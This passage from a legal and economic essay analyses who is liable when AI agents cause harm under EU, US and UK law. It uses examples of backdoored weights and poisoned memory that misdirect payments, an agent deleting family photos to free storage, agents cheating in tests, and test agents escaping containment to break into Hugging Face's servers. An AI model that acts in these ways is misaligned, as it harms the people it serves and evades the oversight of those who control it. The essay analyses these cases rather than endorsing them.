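- Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

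The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions, but they still help claimants a great deal. The preamble names machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and says that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that it is hard to explain.

She may not need to know which component failed to claim against the software firm. A backdoor in the weights and a poisoned note in the memory are very hard to tell apart after an incident, but the firm sold the weights and the memory as parts of one agent, and a fault in either could make the agent defective. The distinction matters only if she wants to claim against the model provider, because that claim depends on the provider being liable for its own component.

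If one product has proved defective, a court may find another from the same production series defective without examining it, which may make later victims' claims easier to prove. This could apply to exact copies of a model's weights. It is harder to apply to a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

#### A defect that nobody could have found

A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and it seems well suited to backdoors. The test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a software firm can't argue that it had no researchers who could run a scanner.

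Whether a backdoor is discoverable in this sense will probably depend on how the court frames the question. A provider can argue that no known method reliably finds an unknown trigger in a trillion weights. The resident can reply that the provider had the training data, that searching it might have found the poisoned examples, and that Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in a test on small models. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments, but the manufacturer bears the burden of proof.

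The defence also depends on the state of knowledge during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A provider that runs its own model behind an API therefore has to keep up with new detection methods. A provider whose weights others have downloaded will argue that its control over them ended on the day of release.

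EU states may drop the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's bill does so and lists nine states that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. People harmed by the same backdoor could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

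#### Retrained and free models

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. Heavy retraining of a base model could well count as a substantial modification.

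The company that modified the product has a defence if the defect lies in a part it didn't touch. This makes sense for a rebuilt car with its original brakes, but it is harder to apply to a model, because further training can shift weights throughout the model and a backdoor has no separate part that an engineer could point to. The original provider also has a defence if its model was probably free of the defect on release, and it could cite Hu and colleagues' result to argue this. Each company would then blame the other's training, and the resident's safest route would be her claim against the seller of the agent.

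The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. This would protect a maintainer like Lasse Collin of XZ Utils. It may not protect a company like Moonshot, which gives away weights but has commercial partnerships around them, because supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. Weights also may not count as open-source software if the provider withholds the training data and code.

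#### Who pays in the end

When several companies are liable, the resident can claim the full amount from any of them. No contract can limit what they owe her, and no national law can cap it. The limit of 12 months' fees in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms doesn't bind her, and neither does the disclaimer in Moonshot's licence.

Suppose a software firm pays an injured person €200,000 and then tries to recover the money from the model provider. The Product Liability Directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to the injured person, but it leaves claims between companies to national law. A liability cap in the firm's contract with the provider could therefore leave the firm with most of the bill.

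The directive complicates this by expressly letting a manufacturer waive its claim against a small company that supplied defective software. A lawyer could argue that a waiver in favour of a large provider must then be invalid. But Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's bill left the rule out as unnecessary under existing contract law, which suggests that the German government thought companies could agree to such waivers anyway. If that view is right, the directive gives the resident a good chance of being paid, but often by the integrator rather than the company that could have searched the training data.

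### A consumer's data destroyed

Suppose instead that a household's agent deletes ten years of family photographs to free up storage. It does this because it learned in training that deleting files gets the job done, not because anyone attacked it. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that a person doesn't use for professional purposes. The test is whether the product is safe, so it doesn't matter whether the fault was planted or accidental. The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

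But the compensation may be small. It covers material losses, including the cost of restoring the files. If the family had a free backup, there may be no loss to compensate. Whether they can claim for distress depends on national law. If the folder also held the accounts of a parent's design business, the directive wouldn't cover those, since it excludes data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. If the agent had sent the photographs to a stranger instead of deleting them, the family would have to rely on data protection law.

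### A business that loses money

The wholesaler cannot recover its €40,000 under the directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim. The loss is also purely economic, since nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The European Parliament and Council state in the preamble that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. For the same reason, a private person whose agent sent €40,000 of savings to a thief would get nothing under the directive, even if the fault clearly lay in the model's weights.

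The argument for this limit is that financial losses can spread from firm to firm without any natural end, and that companies can in theory protect themselves by contract or insurance. But the limit excludes much of the harm one would expect from a backdoored payment or office agent, and the contracts in question protect the provider.

The wholesaler keeps whatever rights it has under its contracts and under national negligence law, which varies by country. French courts can in principle award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German negligence law mostly protects health, property and similar interests. In either country, the wholesaler would have to show that the provider was careless, and could not rely on the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions.

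### Which states have passed it into law

A directive binds states, which have to write it into their own law before people can generally rely on it against a company. The deadline for doing so is 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve more states had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

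Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October. Austria had still not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December. Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament (Sveriges riksdag). In the first months, then, a resident with a broken arm may have a much better claim in Germany than in Spain.

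### The directive the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, alongside the product rules. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, whether brought by individuals or companies. Its two main provisions would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. For the presumption to apply, the claimant would have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the system, and prove that the system's output caused the damage. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the link was excessively difficult to prove.

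The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. The debate returned this autumn, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October over whether to bring the rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

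Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Wanting to see how existing rules work before adding to them is reasonable, but the Act's rules impose duties to act, and a wholesaler that has lost €40,000 can't collect damages under them.

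Reviving the withdrawn proposal would help less than either side's speeches suggest. Van Sparrentak, a supporter, used the example of a charger, but that is a case of liability without fault, which the Product Liability Directive already extends to software that injures people. The withdrawn proposal dealt with fault, and would have let the wholesaler sue only where national law compensates financial loss. The wholesaler would still have had to prove that the provider did something wrong, and couldn't have used the proposal's disclosure rule to see the training records, because a payment agent isn't high-risk.

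A new act would add more if it covered testing. The Product Liability Directive applies once a product is on the EU market or in use there, so it may not cover harm that a model does from a laboratory in California before its release. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under the directive in any case when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July, because it is a company.

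## Who is liable in the United States and the United Kingdom?

Hugging Face would be better placed in an American court, where companies as well as people can sue for carelessness. The United States has no general statute on liability for AI, so most claims rest on tort law, the rules on when one party must compensate another for harm other than a breach of contract. Judges developed these rules state by state, so a claim that succeeds in California may fail in Ohio. British law grew from the same roots, and courts in both countries are reluctant to award compensation for lost money.

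### Claims start with the deployer

A Canadian small-claims case shows why most claims will reach the deployer first. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could pay full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, posted elsewhere on the site, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

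Rivers found Air Canada liable because it had put the answer on its own website without taking reasonable care that it was accurate. The finding didn't depend on who had built the chatbot or why it got the policy wrong. Customers know which company they dealt with but usually don't know whose model it uses. The deployer therefore pays first, then finds out whether its contracts let it recover anything from a supplier.

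American courts will probably reach the same result through agency law, which covers cases where one party acts on another's behalf. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The law firm doubts that courts will treat an AI system as an independent legal actor, and expects them to ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct. A bookkeeping firm that lets an agent pay its clients' bills has authorised it to make payments, even if the firm did not authorise the particular payment that went to a thief.

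### Negligence

A claimant suing the model provider will usually plead negligence. She has to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

If the resident whose garage door closed on her arm lived in California, the provider's ignorance of her and her garage would be a weak defence, because courts generally ask whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. A provider that sells a model for use in agents can foresee that a hidden fault will do damage in somebody's system. Researchers have published experiments with backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017, so the provider can hardly claim the danger was unknown. The attacker's crime doesn't automatically excuse the provider either. If a careful provider would have taken precautions because of the risk of such an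 attack, a provider that took none can still be liable.

It is harder to prove that the provider did too little. Many American courts use some version of a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, L the size of the loss and P the probability that the precaution would have prevented it. Suppose a thorough search of the training data costs $5 million, and a backdoor would cost all the provider's customers together $200 million. Skipping the search is careless if it had more than a 2.5 per cent chance of preventing that loss. Nobody can say whether it did, since nobody knows how common backdoors are or how many a search would find. A provider that ran the checks its competitors run, and missed the backdoor anyway, would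 probably win. Frankfurt Kurnit warns, however, that what passes for reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards harden.

Accidental misbehaviour may be easier to litigate. Gray Swan's tracker shows some commercial models cheating in under 1 per cent of runs and others in more than half. If one of the worst models destroys a deployer's files, the deployer can argue that a competitor had already built a better-behaved model.

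Once an American claim survives the first motions to dismiss it, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. This also helps the resident, because the documents could include training records. European lawmakers had to write a special directive to give claimants this advantage. A business that agreed to arbitration in its provider's standard terms will usually get fewer documents.

American juries already divide fault between defendants. Suppose a jury awards the resident $60,000 for medical bills and $200,000 for pain, and finds the software firm 75 per cent at fault and the model provider 25 per cent. In a California negligence case, she can collect the whole $60,000 from either company, but each owes only its own share of the award for pain. The provider therefore owes her at most $110,000 and the software firm at most $210,000. The jury needs evidence to set the percentages,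 however, and the logs may not show whether the cause was a backdoor or a poisoned memory.

### Is a model a product?

Under product liability, the resident would not have to prove carelessness, at least for some defects. Courts long treated software as a service or as information. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product mainly as a tangible thing, but the definition can include other items that people distribute and use in much the same way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, found that the chatbot app Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A claim about an agent that closes a garage door fits the design category better than a claim about a chatbot does, because the complaint is about what the agent did.

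Much may then depend on how the court classifies the defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A planted backdoor looks like such a departure. But manufacturing defects usually affect only a few units, while every copy of a backdoored model contains the backdoor. A provider could therefore argue that the backdoor is a design defect, for which most states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

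The model provider supplies only a component of the agent. Under the *Restatement*, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. Otherwise, it is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective. For example, a gravel supplier may be liable if its gravel was contaminated, but not merely because the road built with it was badly designed.

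A backdoor resembles contamination, so the rule offers the provider little protection if the resident can prove that the backdoor was in the weights the provider supplied. The rule protects the provider far more when the harm comes from an accidental tendency that appears only in certain conditions, as with the agents that seldom cheated alone but copied a teammate's cheat. The provider would argue that the model was a sound component and the team was badly designed. It could also point to any fine-tuning, because strict liability generally requires that the product reached the user without substantial change.

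PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a lawsuit that could add to the law on these questions. Florida's attorney general sued on 1 June on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. But OpenAI both trained the model behind ChatGPT and sells the finished service, so the rule on component suppliers may not come up.

### The $2 million again

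The resident has a broken arm, but the bookkeeping firm's client only lost money, $2 million of it, to a stranger. American tort law mostly does not compensate purely financial losses.

The leading California case arose from a gas leak that began near Los Angeles in 2015. Thousands of residents left, and local shops lost their customers. The shops sued the gas company for negligence, and in 2019 the state's supreme court ruled against them. Their losses were real and foreseeable, but the court saw no sensible way to limit liability once it allowed claims from businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage. A fault in a widely used model poses the same difficulty.

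The same court made an exception in 1979, when it let an airport restaurant sue a contractor with which it had no contract. The contractor's slow renovation had kept the restaurant closed, and the work was intended to affect that particular restaurant. The bookkeeping firm's client would struggle to show anything similar, since the provider sold access to a general-purpose model and didn't know that the client existed. Negligent misrepresentation, the ground on which Moffatt won, is another exception in many states, but it requires a false statement on which the claimant relied, and the client presumably never read the provider's documents. A court would normally hold the bookkeeping firm itself to its contract, including the cap at 12 months' fees.

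The client is therefore left with its claim against the bookkeeping firm, which may not have $2 million.

### AB 316 and the transparency laws

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the argument that Air Canada tried. According to PYMNTS, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI itself caused the harm. The wording covers everyone from the model provider to the deployer, whether or not a person was watching the agent.

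AB 316 prevents both the software firm and the model provider from blaming the agent's autonomy for the broken arm. It still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other companies. The firm can therefore blame the provider, and the provider can reply that the firm let the agent open and close doors on the basis of a stranger's message, but the statute contains no guidance for a jury choosing between them.

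Other state laws bind the largest developers directly. California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, which is far more harm than a misdirected payment would cause. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, so the law gives victims no claim, though a provider's published safety framework might help them show that the provider ignored its own standards.

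### The Hugging Face case

Agents run by OpenAI itself caused the incident that has done most to bring these questions into court. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports that in July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

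On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were already getting out, and that it deliberately removes safeguards from models during testing. OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but according to the complaint it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

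*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Its argument that other laboratories have identified the same problem may not help it much in court, because a danger the whole industry knows about is, if anything, easier to foresee.

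Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. It could count many more, such as one for every customer OpenAI misled. The penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face.

Developers may learn a good deal from the case about how carefully they have to contain their agents. But Bonta relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The court could rule for either side without deciding whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care in negligence. It also has no reason to divide a duty between companies, because OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment, chose the task and ran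 the agents. If a wholesaler's payment agent broke into a supplier's systems, at least two companies would share those jobs, and each could argue that the other had done its part carelessly.

Advocacy groups filed a broader suit a few days before California did. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents that acted without human control. Their examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They rely on the same unfair competition law and ask for a court order, so a win would not compensate anyone either.

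### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration is relying on this kind of litigation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

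Bessent has a point, since a company that expects to pay for damage will look for ways to prevent it, including ways no regulator would have thought of. But the creators often aren't liable. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt current law is enough, and that it is unclear whether the builder of a model or the business using it would be to blame. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, pointed out that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable".

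Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called agents tools at a conference on 25 September and resisted the idea that they "break loose" with wills of their own, according to Hennis (2026) in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. Ferguson said that where companies had described systems beyond human control, the audit trails later showed the systems carrying out someone's instructions. Hennis concludes that liability will often fall on the deployer's own staff, who wrote the instruction and chose the agent's permissions.

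This works well for a careless instruction, such as letting an agent merge customer records with nobody checking the result, but badly for a backdoor. The bookkeeping firm told its agent to pay a client's bill, and the agent paid a thief instead because an attacker had put a backdoor in the model's weights. Only the attacker wanted that payment, and the firm will probably never find them.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This would cover another incident like Hugging Face's, but not a misdirected payment. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, which would remove the argument over Hand's formula. How much it would help the bookkeeping firm's client depends on whether it covers purely financial losses. An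 earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, deals more directly with how liability is divided between companies. It would class AI systems as products, and treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

### The United Kingdom

British regulators have focused on the deployer. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for an agent just as they are for an employee, "even if someone else designed or provides the AI agent". The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. The Financial Conduct Authority likewise holds that financial companies and their senior managers keep their obligations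 when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

On 30 October these two regulators, together with the data protection and communications regulators, issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) presents the statement as an account of how existing law applies to personal AI agents, such as those that shop or send email for a consumer. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers to set out what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). The regulators agree that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. This protects customers, who don't have to know whose model the agent used, but it leaves the deployer to settle with its provider how responsibility is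 divided between them.

English tort law won't help that deployer much. In *Spartan Steel*, a 1973 case, a contractor's excavator cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It got nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off, because that loss didn't follow from any damage to its property. A payment to a thief would normally be unrecoverable for the same reason.

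The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault, but only for injury and damage to private property, and it was written for goods. It probably covers a garage door sold with faulty software inside it, but it is doubtful whether it covers an agent that the householder downloads separately. The Law Commission announced a review of the product liability rules in 2025. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may help a deployer more. If English law governs the contract, a supplier generally has to show that a liability cap in its standard terms was reasonable in order to enforce it. A court might well find a cap of one year's fees reasonable for a cheap general-purpose service.

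### Has any court divided the liability?

No court appears to have divided liability for an agent's action between the company that trained the model and a different company that deployed it. A few American cases have come close enough to show how a court might do so.

In the Character.AI case, a mother sued the app's maker and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model technology into the app. Judge Conway let that claim go ahead on the theory that Google was a component manufacturer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a court had decided what share of the liability, if any, Google should bear.

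Job applicants have also brought discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening applications. A court allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. PYMNTS notes that this could make the vendor directly liable alongside the employer. Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of a shopping agent, rather than the customers who asked the agent to log into their Amazon accounts. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction. The court held that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's, and the case is now before an appeals court.

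In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) wrote on 2 December that essential gaps remained in liability for agents, "especially for AI model developers". The standard terms require arbitration of disputes between providers and their business customers, so the first decision to divide liability for a faulty model may never be published.

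## Who should carry the risk, and what would make them able to?

Writers disagree about who should be liable for losses caused by a faulty model. Some would hold the deployer liable, some the provider, and others whichever company controls the part that failed. The choice matters even before a failure occurs, because a company that expects to pay for one has a reason to prevent it.

### The deployer chose the agent

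The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company answers for the mistakes of a writer it employs and must honour contracts its representatives sign. If it could avoid liability by blaming software for the same mistakes, it would have a reason to replace its staff with AI even if the AI did the job badly. Schneier cites a German court that in June 2026 held Google liable for its AI summaries of search results and rejected the defence that users know to check them.

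The deployer also decides how much damage a failure can do. The furniture wholesaler chose to let an agent pay invoices, gave it access to the bank account, and could have had a clerk confirm each new account number. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues on economic grounds that a deployer that bears its own losses will rely on an agent only as far as the benefit justifies the risk. It could avoid all damage by checking every output, but it would then lose most of the benefit. Herbosch would not let a deployer recover from the developer for harm that the deployer's own carelessness caused.

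People who take this side can also argue that every one of these risks has an owner. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and British regulators hold deployers responsible no matter who designed the agent. For a customer who wants to know whom to sue, this is largely right, and the customer doesn't have to find out whose model was involved.

It is less convincing as an account of prevention. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when software providers shift it onto users who lack practical control. The paper is discussing the EU's AI Act, but the point is general. Making the wholesaler liable for a hidden trigger gives it a reason to look for the trigger but no means of finding it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best what they will do with an AI system but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the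 chain. The deployer's liability still has some preventive effect, since a wholesaler that expects to pay will probably attend to its list of approved accounts sooner, and may switch to a safer provider if it can identify one.

A small deployer also can't always pay for the harm its agent causes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a firm takes too little care when the harm it may cause exceeds its assets. A bookkeeping firm with assets of $200,000 loses the same amount whether its agent misdirects $200,000 or $2 million, so it has no reason of its own to guard against the additional $1.8 million loss.

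Pressure on the deployer might still influence the company that designed the model, but not always helpfully. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyses a doctor who is liable for relying on an AI tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. The doctor may overuse the tool for those patients when liability is low, underuse it when liability is moderate, and overuse it again when liability is high, depending on how strongly liability changes the AI firm's design. This result is theoretical and concerns a defect that can show up in performance figures. A hidden trigger would presumably give the designer an even weaker signal.

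### The provider made the model

Only the provider can search the original training data, and one search protects every customer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that companies will look for risks and build protections before release if they have to pay for harm.

Herbosch also supports this side when deployers can't judge the risk. If a developer could tell its customers exactly how an agent might fail, they would choose better agents and the market would reward safety. But a developer can't fully inform customers if it can't fully predict how its own system will behave. Liability should therefore push developers to improve their agents, and more strongly as the agents become more complex. For self-driving cars, Herbosch thinks liability without fault is probably best.

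Herbosch also sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the resident whose garage door broke her arm, since she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. However, Herbosch treats everyone who builds the agent as a single "developer", which leaves open whether Moonshot or Anysphere would be liable for a fault in Composer 2. Herbosch expects the same economic principles to settle that question.

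Some European politicians want more protection from providers for another reason. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law. Uuk said the public and European businesses are not fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

If providers paid for everything, though, deployers would have less reason to be careful. A note by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, considers an agent that departs from its instructions and causes losses to outsiders. Strict liability could spare the victims a dispute over each company's share, but it might also leave liability without clear limits and encourage those who no longer pay to be careless. A provider that gives its model weights away collects no fees from those users to cover claims, so it might stop releasing the weights.

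### Each company for what it controls

The obvious compromise is to make each company liable for its own part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would make whoever controls a layer responsible for its failures. Recording a deployer as the owner of the finished system wouldn't by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control. Under this rule, the provider would be responsible for poisoned training data, and the wholesaler for giving the agent more access than it needed.

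*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents that act in people's online accounts. The agent provider is responsible for actions outside the permitted scope and for missing logs, while the account holder is responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding a required warning. The website where the agent acts also has duties. The scheme does not treat the model's trainer as a separate party, so an agent provider that bought its model elsewhere would apparently be responsible for actions that a backdoor caused.

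If liability is divided by layer, someone also has to establish which layer failed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) looks for precedents in areas where causes are hard to separate. One is American law on cleaning up polluted sites. As the paper describes it, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can prove otherwise. Another is the American vaccine injury fund, where about 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.

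A fund like this could pay the wholesaler even if nobody ever learned whether the weights or the memory caused the loss. But if every company paid the same levy however careful it was, the fund would give none of them a reason to prevent the next loss. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* presents such pools as an addition to liability for fault, not a replacement.

### The cheapest cost avoider

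The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. He proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce this total at the least expense. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost and skip the rest.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, built a legal test on this idea. Under their test, a court only has to decide which party was in the better position to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would have prevented, and to act on that comparison. Learned Hand's formula requires the court to make the comparison itself. A judge could therefore apply Calabresi and Hirschoff's test without knowing how many backdoors a data search finds.

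The test is hard to apply to a backdoored payment agent because there are two good candidates. The wholesaler can check account numbers most cheaply, while the provider can most cheaply search the training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of it under the rule will tend to invest too little in reducing it.

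An invented example shows how much this matters. A thousand deployers run payment agents on the same model, and together they expect to lose $20 million a year to a hidden fault, or $20,000 each. For $4 million, the provider can search its training data more thoroughly, which halves the expected loss. For $4,000 each, or $4 million in total, the deployers can check every new account number, which also halves the loss. The yearly cost to everyone together is then:

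- neither control: $20 million in losses;
- one control, on either side: $4 million + $10 million = $14 million;
- both controls: $8 million + $5 million = $13 million.

Using both controls is best, but most simple rules produce only one. If the deployers bear every loss, each will spend $4,000 on checks to save $10,000, but the provider won't search its data because it saves nothing by doing so. If the provider bears every loss, it will search its data, but the deployers will have no reason to check anything.

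Splitting the losses equally also fails, though it seems a fair way to involve both sides. Suppose the deployers already check account numbers and $10 million of losses remain, half of them the provider's. A search would cut the provider's share from $5 million to $2.5 million but cost it $4 million, so it would pay $6.5 million in all. The provider would bear the whole cost of the search and get only half the benefit. If the provider had gone first, the deployers would have the same reason not to check account numbers. Each side would also prefer to wait for the other, because if only one acts, it pays $9 million in all and the other pays $5 million.

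Now suppose the provider has a duty to search its data, and the deployers bear any losses that remain after it does. If the provider skips the search, it owes the deployers their losses, which are $10 million even if they are careful, so it spends $4 million on the search. The deployers know that a provider that has searched will owe them nothing. They would lose $10 million without checks of their own, but spending $4 million on checks cuts the loss to $5 million, for a total of $9 million, so they run the checks. Both sides act, and the total cost is $13 million.

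Shavell sets out the general result, which another economist, John Brown, first proved in 1973. It also works in reverse, so the provider can be liable without fault as long as a deployer that neglected its own checks can't recover anything.

| Rule | Controls that result | Provider pays ($ million) | Deployers pay ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers bear every loss | Deployers' | 0 | 14 | 14 |
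| Provider bears every loss | Provider's | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Each side bears half | One side's | 5 or 9 | 9 or 5 | 14 |
| Duty of care on provider, remaining loss on deployers | Both | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Provider liable without fault, except to careless deployers | Both | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The last two rules cost society the same, but under the duty of care a court has to know what a proper search of training data looks like, while under the reverse rule it only has to know what a careful wholesaler does, which is much easier to find out. However, the reverse rule leaves the provider with losses that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and those could come from every customer at once.

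A middle course is to divide the loss between parties who have both been careful, and *Loss-Sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (2014) studies rules that do this. In the example, each side would spend $4 million and bear $2.5 million of the remaining losses. A side that neglected its control would lose this protection and bear $10 million, so both would still take care. Such rules divide the remaining loss because a company that never bears any of it will do too much of the risky activity, however carefully. For instance, a provider that bore none of it after meeting its duty would have little reason to discourage customers from using its model for large payments.

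### What could go wrong with the example

The example assumes the provider's search halves the loss, but nobody knows whether a real search would. With the deployers' checks in place, $10 million of losses remain, so a $4 million search is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 40 per cent of them. If searches find only one poisoned document in ten, society does better with the deployers' checks alone, and those who would leave the risk with the deployer are right about this case.

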